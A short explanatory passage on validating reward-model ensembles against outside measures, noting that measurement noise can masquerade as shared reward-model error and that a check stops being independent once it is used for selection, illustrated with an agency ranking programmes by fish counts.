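An outside measure has its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the measure looks exactly like a mistake that every reward model in an ensemble shares, so a developer could blame the reward models for noise in the measure. Using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact test and a separate judge, can correct for this.

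The check will still miss anything that the outside measure also leaves out. It stops being independent once people start using it to choose. An agency that began to rank programmes by their fish counts would need a different measure to check its choices.
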